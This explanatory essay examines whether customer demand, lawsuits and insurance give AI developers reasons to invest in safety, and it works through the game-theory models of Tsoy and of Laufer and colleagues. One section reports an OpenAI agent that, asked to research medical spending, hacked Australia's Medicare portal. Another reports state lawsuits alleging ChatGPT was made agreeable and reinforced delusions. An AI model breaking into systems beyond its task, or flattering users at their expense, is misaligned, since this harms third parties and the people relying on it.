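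The government still wanted the product. In April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model, and, according to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to deploy it. A developer with an exceptional model can refuse a contract term and still have something the buyer needs, though a developer with an ordinary model would probably be replaced.

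### How other customers reacted

More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic about the government's actions, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Some of this evidence comes from Anthropic's statements to the court. The company had reason to stress the damage, but the government didn't dispute the statements.

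These customers were afraid of losing their own government business, or of relying on a supplier that the government might cripple. They didn't necessarily object to the limits, since few of them wanted to run autonomous weapons, but the effect on Anthropic was the same as if they had objected. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute may lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

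Consumers, by contrast, favoured Claude after OpenAI's deal with the US Department of War. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, analysed data from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On 28 February, the day after the deal, the number of Americans deleting ChatGPT almost quadrupled. Claude rose to first place in Apple's American app store, and its subscription revenue from the app grew by 60 per cent in two days. Fortune (2026) reported, using Anthropic's figures, that more than a million people signed up for Claude every day the following week.

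*Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes this surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may fit together better than critics had assumed. The paid subscriptions support that reading, but the surge did little harm to OpenAI. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell only 2 per cent from the previous week, although visits to its website fell by 17 per cent. Its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's, but Lee's figures cover only the first few days. The public was also reacting to a front-page dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which each company had publicly taken a side. Most safety work is much less visible, and a developer that spends six more weeks testing for biological risks gives customers no reason to switch apps.

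Anthropic's annualised sales rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed a confidential draft prospectus, according to Particle News. The dispute didn't stop the company growing, but the growth can't be attributed to it either, because demand for AI was rising quickly and a court had blocked the ban since 26 March.

When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, to 45 per cent over three months, Mowshowitz mostly blamed the quality of its models compared with its rivals'. He also mentioned customers' trouble with a safety measure, Anthropic's rule on storing prompts. If he is right, the rule lost Anthropic sales because it interfered with something customers valued more.

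### Whose losses customers pay to prevent

The evidence of demand is strongest where the buyer would suffer the harm, and it thins out as the harm moves further away.

| Harm | Who suffers | How the buyer finds out | Evidence that customers pay to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | The buyer and its customers | Contract review, or a breach | Good: a Dutch bank reportedly turned down Claude on Azure, and regulated firms made Anthropic change its storage rule |
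| Wrong or embarrassing answers | Mostly the buyer | Complaints, within days | Fair: companies sell filters for this, and weaker models lose sales |
| Surveillance and autonomous weapons | The public | News reports | Mixed: new consumer subscriptions on one side, the Pentagon's ban on the other |
| Help with cyberattacks or weapons | Strangers | Probably never | Very little: Microsoft ranks models on it, with no known effect on sales |

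Some buyers do have a stake in the last row. Banks are frequent targets of cyberattacks, so the German bank might want no model anywhere to help attackers. But buying a safer model for its own website wouldn't achieve that, because attackers would keep using other models.

Suppose AI-assisted attacks cost each of 1,000 banks $100,000 a year, and a model that is much harder to misuse costs each bank $50,000 a year more. A bank that switches alone pays the extra $50,000 and suffers nearly the same attacks as before, so no bank has a reason to go first. If all 1,000 banks refused to buy from any developer whose models helped attackers, the developers might well fix those models, and each bank would be up to $50,000 a year better off.

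This makes the proposal from Cibralic and colleagues more persuasive than it would be as advice to a single company, because they include industry consortia, along with investors and insurers, among the groups that could set safety criteria. A consortium would have to agree on a test, stop members from quietly buying the cheaper model, and avoid breaking competition law. Governments could set criteria more easily, because they buy on a large scale and are supposed to protect people who aren't party to the sale. In 2026, however, the American government used its buying power to get safeguards removed.

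## Can lawsuits and insurance make safety pay?

Lawsuits can make safety pay when victims can identify the company responsible, prove its fault and collect the money. They work poorly for disasters that would cost more than the company owns. Insurance could pay part of the difference, but insurers have lately been excluding AI risks faster than covering them.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, gives managers a reason to weigh the price of a safeguard against the damages it might save. This incentive is commercial, but it exists only because courts make companies pay. Liability also makes it hard to tell which safety work goes beyond the law, because negligence law already requires reasonable care, and nobody will know exactly what that means for AI until judges have decided more cases. A developer that adds a test for fear of lawsuits may exceed the requirements of every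 AI statute and still do only what a court would have expected.

### What prevention is worth to the company

The most a company gains by preventing a harm is roughly:

fall in the chance of harm × chance that a court makes the company pay × amount it would pay

A company found liable pays the damages or the value of its assets, whichever is smaller. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $20 billion of damage from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The safeguard saves society an average of $100 million a year, but the company saves only the share it would have had to pay.

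| Company | Damage | Chance of having to pay | Most it can pay | Worth spending per year | Yearly value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, clearly at fault | $20 billion | 100% | $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Large company, fault hard to prove | $20 billion | 25% | $20 billion | $25 million | $100 million |
| Start-up with $1 billion in assets | $20 billion | 25% | $1 billion | $1.25 million | $100 million |
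| Large company with $500 billion in assets | $2 trillion | 25% | $500 billion | $625 million | $10 billion |

Lawyers call the start-up "judgment-proof". It loses everything whether the attack causes $1 billion or $20 billion of damage, so it has no financial reason to prevent the other $19 billion. Even the richest company in the table would be judgment-proof in a large enough disaster.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many start-ups probably couldn't. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, and its latest reported valuation is $965 billion. The higher valuation makes it easier to raise money for victims, but a disaster could destroy much of that value. If Anthropic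 went bankrupt, victims might have to compete with Google, Amazon and Microsoft for its remaining assets, because it has promised those companies $276 billion.

Trout concludes that limited ability to pay is not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents, and he thinks the race for market share matters more. He is guessing about two men, but larger damages may indeed change little if executives expect to win the race and never have to pay.

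The large cloud providers can afford to pay damages, but a victim may struggle to show that the provider hosting a model caused the harm. If a criminal uses a hosted model to attack a power company, the provider can blame the criminal, the developer that trained the model and the customer whose account the criminal stole.

### Who pays under the contracts

A contract between companies can't stop an injured third party from suing, but it can determine which company pays. Companies usually do this with an indemnity, a promise to defend a customer against certain claims and pay any damages a court awards.

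AI companies' promises to defend customers against legal claims mostly concern copyright. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment of September 2023 promised to defend business customers over what its Copilot assistants produced, and Microsoft soon extended the promise to the OpenAI models it hosts. Google made a similar promise that October. Amazon makes one for its own models, and Anthropic makes one for Claude. The companies probably began with copyright because publishers and artists were already suing AI companies, and business customers worried they would be next.

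Microsoft's promise of legal protection applies only if the customer uses the required filters and doesn't try to copy protected work. A bank that switches the filters off to avoid annoying refusals could lose that protection, so the contract gives it a financial reason to keep them on.

The copyright promises don't cover bad financial advice, leaked account balances or a cyberattack on a third party. Suppose the German bank's assistant misstates the cost of a loan to 5,000 customers, who lose $400 each. The bank owes them $2 million and, under the contract's liability cap, could recover at most $63,000 of it from Anthropic. The bank therefore has a strong reason to test the assistant, but it can't retrain the model. Anthropic can, but because its liability is capped, it has little reason to do so beyond the fear of losing the bank's business.

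OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosts, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This would give hosts a duty they don't have under the statutes on frontier models, and would spread a burden that now falls mainly on developers such as OpenAI.

### When good practice becomes a legal duty

In a negligence suit, the victim must show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Courts often judge this by what similar companies do. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* how a voluntary measure can become the benchmark. Several companies adopt it to deal with a known risk, experts come to regard it as sensible, and it becomes common, though not necessarily universal. A victim can then use it as evidence against a company that did not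 adopt it.

At least twelve developers had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025. If another developer released a dangerous model without testing it, a victim's lawyer could ask why it skipped a step its rivals considered necessary. So a company that does more than the law requires can raise the legal minimum for its competitors, and make it riskier to stop doing the extra work itself.

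The same rule can protect a careless industry. Microsoft, Amazon and Google host other companies' models but leave much of the checking to the developers and customers, so a host could argue, if sued, that it did what every large host does. Courts can reject that defence, as an American appeals court did in 1932 when it found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. But a victim who has to prove a whole industry careless has a harder case than one who can point to a competitor's better practice.

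Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so it could not defend itself by arguing that it followed common practice. But careful companies would have to pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented, and developers might respond by withholding useful models.

### The suits against OpenAI

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026 (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

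The eight states are suing under consumer protection law, so OpenAI's public statements matter as much as ChatGPT's behavior. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of misleading people into believing it had tested ChatGPT adequately. They also cite its agents' attacks on other companies, although most of the alleged victims are ChatGPT users. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young people and wants rules for the whole industry.

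In August, two months after Florida sued, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and stronger protections around suicide and sexual chats. The lawsuits, bad publicity and the prospect of new laws may all have contributed. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the protections didn't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

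Meta's case is better evidence that lawsuits change products. In August 2026, the company ended a trial and settled claims from nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. The payment alone is close to Trout's $20 billion limit for insurance. But dozens of states had sued in 2023, so children used the products for about three more years before the settlement. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

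### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get private data from another health agency, then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

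OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

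Liability gave OpenAI little reason to prevent this incident. Without stolen patient records, the damage consists mostly of the government's costs for investigating and repairing the portal, which are tiny compared with OpenAI's budget. If the same weakness had exposed millions of patients, the damages might have been enormous. A company that looks only at likely damages may therefore treat a near miss as minor, even when it is a sign that something much worse could happen.

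The Australians also learned of the breach from OpenAI. A victim who doesn't know about an attack can't sue, so a developer that looks for its own failures and reports them is more likely to have to pay. Liability may therefore encourage developers to prevent accidents but also to keep quiet about any that happen. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the breach, but it waited four weeks after documenting it.

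Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed the incident. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents with fixed deadlines, and argued that regulation should make the incentives for safety as strong as the market's incentives for speed. OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). Ofonagoro's *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) reports that the government has backed 18 recommendations. These changes followed political pressure rather than a claim for damages.

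US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make developers "liable for what they build and generate" (Uren, 2026, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*). He complained that developers were asking for protection from liability instead. Liability would give them a reason to isolate their models properly during tests, but it depends on victims finding out what happened. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents in which leading developers' models behaved in misaligned ways. Many were probably harmless, but outsiders can't check without the developers' records.

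### What insurers cover

Insurance can compensate victims whom a company couldn't afford to pay. It can also make the company less careful, because the insurer bears part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting their customers, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them.

Trout reported that, at the end of 2025, brokers expected ordinary business policies to pay for most AI harms seen so far, such as invented answers and copyright violations. But those policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, so the economy was largely uninsured against AI catastrophes.

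Cover for the smaller harms has since begun to shrink. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies and is unrelated to the body behind ISO 42001, has written an exclusion for generative AI. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that thousands of general liability policies already include it. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, finds that AI exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover claims over faulty services and advice. Many other policies don't mention AI, so customers and insurers may dispute claims, as Rosanes (2026) explains in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

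An insurance exclusion can encourage care, because a bank that knows it will pay for its AI assistant's mistakes has more reason to choose a reliable model. But Lucas warns that most businesses haven't checked their cover. An exclusion also doesn't help victims if the company that harmed them can't pay.

There is little sign that safer AI companies get cheaper insurance. Trout discusses work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to judge how risky a particular AI company is. They expect premiums to depend on easily verified facts, such as a company's size and sector. Two model hosts of the same size would then pay the same premium even if only one tested the models it sold.

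Insurers can still require customers to take safety measures. Cyber insurers, for example, often require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. But insurers need to know which measures work. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells data for pricing AI risk, so she has a financial interest in the claim. If she is roughly right, insurers can't simply reuse their cyber requirements for AI.

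### When insurers can act as regulators

Trout works for an AI insurer, though it did not fund his paper. He argues that insurance reduces harm only if companies would otherwise take too little care and the insurer has both the means and the motive to correct them. He expects insurance to help most with rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies for many of the faults that hurt customers themselves.

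The evidence he collects from pollution insurance fits this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for disasters such as oil spills tended to reduce harm. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. It can justify that expense because it specialises in one industry and has a monopoly on some of the cover the law requires.

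AI companies and insurers are unlikely to create such an arrangement on their own. A judgment-proof company gains little by insuring against damages it would never pay. Insurers told Trout that a few might sell up to several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

Trout therefore wants the law to require the few most advanced developers to buy at least $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. The insurer would need a strong credit rating and could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. He proposes encouraging the developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make the insurance industry provide the coverage if they don't.

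At a premium of 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. The largest developers could afford that, since Anthropic's minimum commitments to its three hosts average about as much every two days. Suppose the start-up in the table bought a policy that paid the first $2 billion of damages, and the insurer cut the premium by whatever the safeguard saved it. The safeguard would then be worth $3.75 million a year to the start-up. That is three times as much as before, but still far below the $25 million it is worth to a large company with the same chance of having to pay. To close the gap, the start-up would need $19 billion of cover on top of its own $1 billion.

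The rule would bind Google or Microsoft only if their own models were among the most advanced, and it would not apply to their work as hosts. Trout also expects the largest companies to use captives unless the law forbids it. A captive is an insurer that a company owns and that covers only that company, so it has little reason to contradict its owner about a profitable launch.

Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about pricing are a serious objection to the plan. Insurers failed to foresee the scale of terrorism losses in 2001 or of business closures during the pandemic, and AI changes faster than either risk did. Trout replies that governments didn't foresee them either, and that even a crude price would make developers pay something now for risks they prefer to ignore. That is reasonable, but a premium based only on a developer's size would encourage it to do less business rather than run better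 tests.

A single insurer might also prefer low standards. Where courts judge negligence by common practice, new safety research can raise the standard and so increase claims against the insurer's other customers. Trout proposes strict liability to fix this, so the plan would need two changes in the law.

Insurance depends on someone having a valid claim. Trout accepts that it works badly for harms spread over many people or with no clear cause, and that nobody can insure against human extinction. He also acknowledges that governments might leave AI expertise to insurers and never build their own. He replies that private insurance can lead to public rules. Car insurers, for example, promoted the airbag and then lobbied the government to require it.

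## How much safety would a profit-seeking supplier provide?

A supplier that cares only about profit will pay for some safety even without legal requirements or liability, because customers pay more for a model that causes them fewer accidents. It will usually pay for less safety than it and its customers would choose together, and neither has a financial reason to count harm to strangers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, calculates how far the supplier falls short of that joint choice for ordinary errors such as rude replies and bad advice.

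### One supplier and five banks

Tsoy's game has one supplier, which trains a language model and sells access to it, and several competing firms that build the model into their products. The supplier is a developer selling its own model, and the firms are deployers. Suppose the German bank and four rivals all use the same supplier's model for their assistants. The companies move in this order:

1. The supplier decides how much safety training to give the model.
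2. Each bank bargains with the supplier over the fee for access.
3. Each bank decides how much safety training to add for its own assistant.
4. The banks decide how much to sell, and customers' demand sets the prices.

Everyone looks ahead, so the supplier knows at the start how its training will affect the fees and the banks' own work.

The assistant makes a bank cheaper to run but also causes accidents. It might give a customer bad legal advice, for example, and cost the bank a fine or some of its good name. Tsoy measures safety work in training examples and writes a bank's cost per unit sold as:

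c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the accident cost that training can reduce. The bank adds k examples of its own, and n is the number of examples the supplier used, plus one for the model's baseline safety. The exponent β sets how fast accidents become rarer with more data. At β = 0.5, halving accidents takes four times as much data. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much less general examples help a particular bank than examples from its own business. At ρ = 0.5, 250,000 of the supplier's examples help as much as 500 of the bank's.

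Tsoy takes this formula from research on how AI models' errors shrink as their training data grow. Economists who study computer security had already used it for the risk of a break-in.

### How much safety each bank wants

A bank weighs the profit it loses to accidents against the price of more examples. If λ is the price of one of its own examples, and A is the profit it loses when its cost per unit rises by one, it minimises:

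Ab / (k + n^ρ)^β + λk

It stops buying when another example would save exactly what it costs. That gives a target for the total, counting the supplier's contribution:

k_m = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

The bank buys whatever the supplier hasn't covered, k_m − n^ρ, or nothing if the supplier has covered it all. Suppose each of the bank's examples costs $40, because staff have to write it, and Ab is $16.7 million (both numbers are invented). The table shows the bank's costs before any help from the supplier.

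| Total examples | Profit lost to accidents | Cost of examples | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $373,000 | $80,000 | $453,000 |
| 3,520 (the bank's target) | $281,000 | $141,000 | $422,000 |
| 5,000 | $236,000 | $200,000 | $436,000 |

The bank accepts $281,000 in accident losses because preventing more accidents would cost more than it saved. The security economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found a general limit on such spending. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that, under a wide range of assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37 per cent of the loss it expects if it does nothing. If the supplier's training is already equivalent to 500 examples, the bank would lose $747,000 by adding none. It spends $121,000, or 16 per cent of that. So a company that spends far less on safety than its accidents cost isn't necessarily neglecting its own interests.

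Competition pushes the banks' target up. The full expression for A is:

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

There are m banks and M consumers, and q is roughly what each consumer buys from each bank. Substitutability, γ, runs from near 0, when customers see the banks' services as unrelated, to near 1, when they see them as identical. If the supplier and the banks instead chose the target that maximised their combined profit, they would replace A with a smaller number:

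A_ind = 2Mq / (2 + γ(m − 1))

Most of the terms cancel when we compare the two targets:

k_m / k_ind = ((2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ))^(1/(1 + β))

With five banks, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, this is (3.5 / 1.5)^(2/3), or about 1.76. Each bank aims for 3,520 examples, while their combined profit would be highest at 2,000 each. The extra data results in about 25 per cent fewer accidents than they would have with 2,000.

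The banks overshoot because a safer assistant wins customers from rivals. When one bank cuts its accident costs, about 57 cents of every dollar it gains comes from the other four banks' profits, so the industry gains only 43 cents. But customers gain about 64 cents from lower prices. Tsoy calls the sum of profits and customers' gains "market welfare". It would be highest at about 3,680 examples, only 5 per cent above what the banks choose. With eight or more banks and the same substitutability, the banks would overshoot that figure too.

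This is encouraging for anyone who hopes markets will deliver safety, but it concerns competition between deployers, not races between developers to release new models. Adding more banks doesn't make each assistant safer. The same consumers divide their business among more banks, so each bank sells less, has less to lose from accidents and sets a lower safety target.

### Why a supplier that nobody can sue still invests

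In Tsoy's basic game, the supplier isn't liable for accidents, and they don't hurt its reputation. It still invests in safety because doing so lets it charge the bank a higher fee. The bank and the supplier split the bank's gain from using the model, after subtracting the bank's accident losses and safety spending. The supplier's share, φ, measures its bargaining power. So if the supplier's training saves a bank $20,000 and φ is 0.5, the supplier can raise that bank's fee by $10,000.

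So moving existing liability from the banks to the supplier would not change safety. The supplier would charge for the added risk, and the banks would pay the higher fee out of what they saved on liability. Tsoy shows this in an extension of the game in which the two sides agree on both the fee and the bank's safety work.

Lawyers and economists usually expect the opposite, that a party will do too little to prevent harm if the rules don't expose it to any liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this standard view. The two positions differ mainly in what they assume a customer can see and negotiate. Fees can replace liability if the customer knows how safe the model is and can refuse to pay full price for a risky one. The German bank buys Claude at a list price, under a contract that caps Anthropic's liability, and can't inspect how Anthropic trained it. The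 standard view is probably the better guide for a customer in that position.

In Tsoy's game, creating new liability, rather than transferring existing liability, has two effects. It makes each accident more expensive, so companies have more reason to prevent them. It also makes the business less profitable, so companies sell less and have less reason to invest. Safety improves if training can prevent most of the accidents, but it can get worse if most would happen anyway.

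Companies can also respond to liability by using AI less, which may take access away from the people the law was meant to protect. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) studies a rule that makes doctors liable for relying on a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. In the paper's game-theoretic model, doctors may stop using the tool for those patients while continuing to use it for everyone else.

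### Why the supplier stops at a quarter

Now suppose the supplier can generate examples by machine for 10 cents each, a price Tsoy calls λ_p. As long as the banks are still adding data of their own, and the supplier charges a flat subscription, it uses n_s examples. The number that would be best for the supplier and banks together is n_s^opt:

n_s = (mφρλ / λ_p)^(1/(1 − ρ))

n_s^opt = (mρλ / λ_p)^(1/(1 − ρ))

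The only difference is φ. With φ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the supplier uses 0.5², or a quarter, of the joint optimum.

| | Supplier decides alone | Best for all six companies, given the banks' target |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's examples | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Supplier's spending | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Worth to each bank, in its own examples | 500 | 1,000 |
| Examples each bank adds | 3,020 | 2,520 |
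| Each bank's spending | $120,800 | $100,800 |
| Total safety of each assistant | 3,520 | 3,520 |
| Spending by all six | $629,000 | $604,000 |

The missing 750,000 examples would cost the supplier $75,000 and save the five banks $100,000. But the supplier could recover only half of that saving through higher fees, so it would lose $25,000 on the work. The banks would cover that loss if they acted as a group, but each negotiates separately after the supplier has finished training, when a bank gains nothing by paying for work it will get anyway.

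The assistants end up equally safe in both columns. As long as the banks top up what the supplier provides, they determine the total, so the supplier's shortfall only shifts work onto them. Each bank writes 500 more examples at $40 each to replace something the supplier could have produced for far less. This wastes money but causes no additional accidents.

The shortfall is larger when the supplier charges by the token, as hosts mostly do. A fee per token raises the bank's cost on every sale, so the bank loses some business to its rivals. In the example, the bank loses $1.17 for every dollar the supplier collects, so the two have less to share. The supplier uses only 18 per cent of the joint optimum.

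Tsoy doesn't model a cloud provider that resells another company's model, but the same formula gives a rough idea of its incentives. Suppose a host did the general safety training itself and kept 16 per cent of any increase in the fee, the average share that Amazon and Google earned on Anthropic's sales in 2025. It would collect 8 per cent of what the banks saved instead of 50 per cent, and would use 0.08², or 0.64 per cent, of the joint optimum, which is 6,400 examples instead of a million. The exact figure means little because hosts usually test and filter models instead of training them. But a company gains less from preventing accidents when it keeps a smaller share of the fee, and a company that only hosts models keeps a small share.

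With enough customers, the supplier does all the training, because each round helps every bank at once. If 20 banks shared the same consumers, each would want only about 1,850 examples. The supplier would provide the equivalent of about 1,900 for each assistant, a little over half of what the five larger banks had. When the supplier does all the training, its bargaining power affects how safe the assistants are, as well as who pays.

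Tsoy finds that rival suppliers lower the fee each bank pays, because they give it a better alternative, but don't change the level of investment as long as switching costs the bank something. The same is true when a free open model is available but the banks don't use it. A bank that does use it gets no safety training from a paid supplier and has to write all 3,520 examples itself, which costs an extra $20,000.

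### What a legal minimum changes

Suppose the law required every bank's assistant to have at least 3,000 examples behind it. The five banks would not have to change anything, because each assistant already has 3,520. They could truthfully advertise that they exceed the legal minimum by 17 per cent, without giving up any profit. Exceeding the law may therefore be better evidence that the legislature set a low minimum than that a company is committed to safety.

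If the law set a minimum of 5,000, each bank would spend about $59,000 more on data and have about 16 per cent fewer accidents. Profits would fall, and if the minimum were much higher, the banks might drop the AI.

The law could instead require the supplier to use a million examples. In this range the rule wouldn't make any assistant safer, because each bank would write 500 fewer examples of its own. But the banks would gain $50,000 in total and the supplier would lose $25,000, leaving the six companies $25,000 better off overall. A supplier might well oppose such a rule because of its own loss, even though the industry as a whole would gain.

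Fines work by making accidents more expensive. If the government doubled b, the accident cost that training can reduce, the banks would use 59 per cent more data and have 21 per cent fewer accidents. Subsidies also work, but the government has to fund them and pay the right company. While the banks are adding to the supplier's data, a subsidy for the banks' data increases the total amount of data, but a subsidy for the supplier's data only lowers everyone's costs.

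All this assumes that inspectors can measure safety and catch every violation. Under that assumption, regulation in Tsoy's game never lowers safety as long as the companies stay in business.

### How a weak rule can make products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a game-theoretic model in which a weak rule that applies only to deployers can leave products less safe than no rule at all.

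Their simplest version has a supplier and one bank. The supplier brings the model up to some level of safety, and the bank can then raise it further. Safer products earn more revenue, and the two companies share it in proportions they have fixed before either does any work. Each pays for its own safety work, and the cost is the square of the amount it adds, so every further step is harder than the last. If they share revenue equally and every other constant is 1, their profits are:

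supplier's profit = ½ × final safety − (supplier's work)²

bank's profit = ½ × final safety − (bank's work)²

With no rule, the supplier does 0.25 and the bank adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5. Each earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the bank's product, which already has a safety level of 0.5, to reach at least 0.4. The supplier knows the bank must now meet that minimum whatever it receives, or give up the product, so the supplier does no safety work. Its share of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves 0.0625 in costs, and its profit rises to 0.2. The bank does all the safety work and keeps 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market. Final safety falls to 0.4, the legal minimum.

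The table applies Laufer and colleagues' formulas to this rule and to several others.

| Rule | Supplier's work | Final safety | Supplier's profit | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Bank must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Bank must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Supplier must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Supplier must reach 0.5 and bank must reach 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

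Any minimum for the bank between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. Below 0.375, the supplier would lose more revenue by doing no safety work than it would save. Above 0.5, the rule requires more safety than the market was already providing, so it can't reduce safety. A strict rule on the bank alone makes the product safe, but the supplier then does just enough to keep the bank from leaving and takes all the profit.

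The last row is the most encouraging, because the product is twice as safe as before and both companies earn more. They couldn't have reached that result by agreement, because once the supplier has done its part, the bank makes more money by adding only 0.25 than by keeping its promise, and the supplier knows this in advance. The law makes the bank's promise credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

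Laufer and colleagues prove that the result extends beyond these numbers. For any split of the revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the bank backfires. The range of rules that backfire is wider when the supplier's share is larger. The researchers also simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares in a fuller version of the game, where the companies can invest in performance as well as safety. Weak rules still backfired when the companies bargained over the split after learning what the rule would be. Rules on the supplier alone did not backfire.

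In the fuller version, rules on both sides can also improve performance if work on either safety or performance lowers the cost of the other. Better training data, for instance, might make a model more accurate and less likely to give dangerous advice. If safety work instead makes performance more expensive, a strict safety rule leads the companies to spend less on performance.

### Why the two games disagree

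A legal minimum set just below the level of safety the market already provides has no effect in Tsoy's game but does harm in Laufer and colleagues' game. Tsoy attributes the difference mostly to two assumptions that Laufer and colleagues make about costs and bargaining.

One difference is when the companies agree on payment and what they divide. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the supplier gets a fixed share of revenue and pays none of the bank's costs. If it cuts its safety work and the law forces the bank to make up the difference, the supplier keeps its share and the bank pays for the extra work. In Tsoy's game, the two sides settle the fee after the supplier has trained the model, and they divide what is left after the bank's safety spending. A supplier that leaves more work to the bank therefore gets a lower fee. It can't profit from a rule that forces the bank to spend more, because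 the rule shrinks the amount they share.

The two games also differ in how a bank reacts to a less safe model. Tsoy's banks always top up to the same target, with or without a law, so a legal minimum below that target doesn't change their behaviour. Without a law, the bank in the other game adds the same 0.25 to whatever it gets, so a supplier that did less would end up with a less safe product and less revenue. The legal minimum removes this incentive to work on safety, because the bank then has to fill the gap. While the firms are topping up, either of Tsoy's assumptions alone would prevent the rule from backfiring.

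Real contracts have features of both games. A developer sets its list price after training the model, as in Tsoy's game, and can charge more for a better one. But it charges by the token, and doesn't charge less when the bank has to spend more on filters and testing. Hosts and developers also agree in advance how to divide revenue from future models. Both arrangements are closer to Laufer and colleagues' game, so the possibility of backfiring is worth taking seriously.

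The EU's rules for high-risk uses may provide a test. From December 2027, they put most of the duties for a loan-assessment system on the bank that builds it and few on the model's developer. If developers then do less to prevent biased answers about borrowers, they will be acting like the supplier in the second game. The separate testing duties for the largest models should limit this effect. So far the evidence is theoretical, since neither paper tests its predictions against what companies have done.

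### What Tsoy's game leaves out

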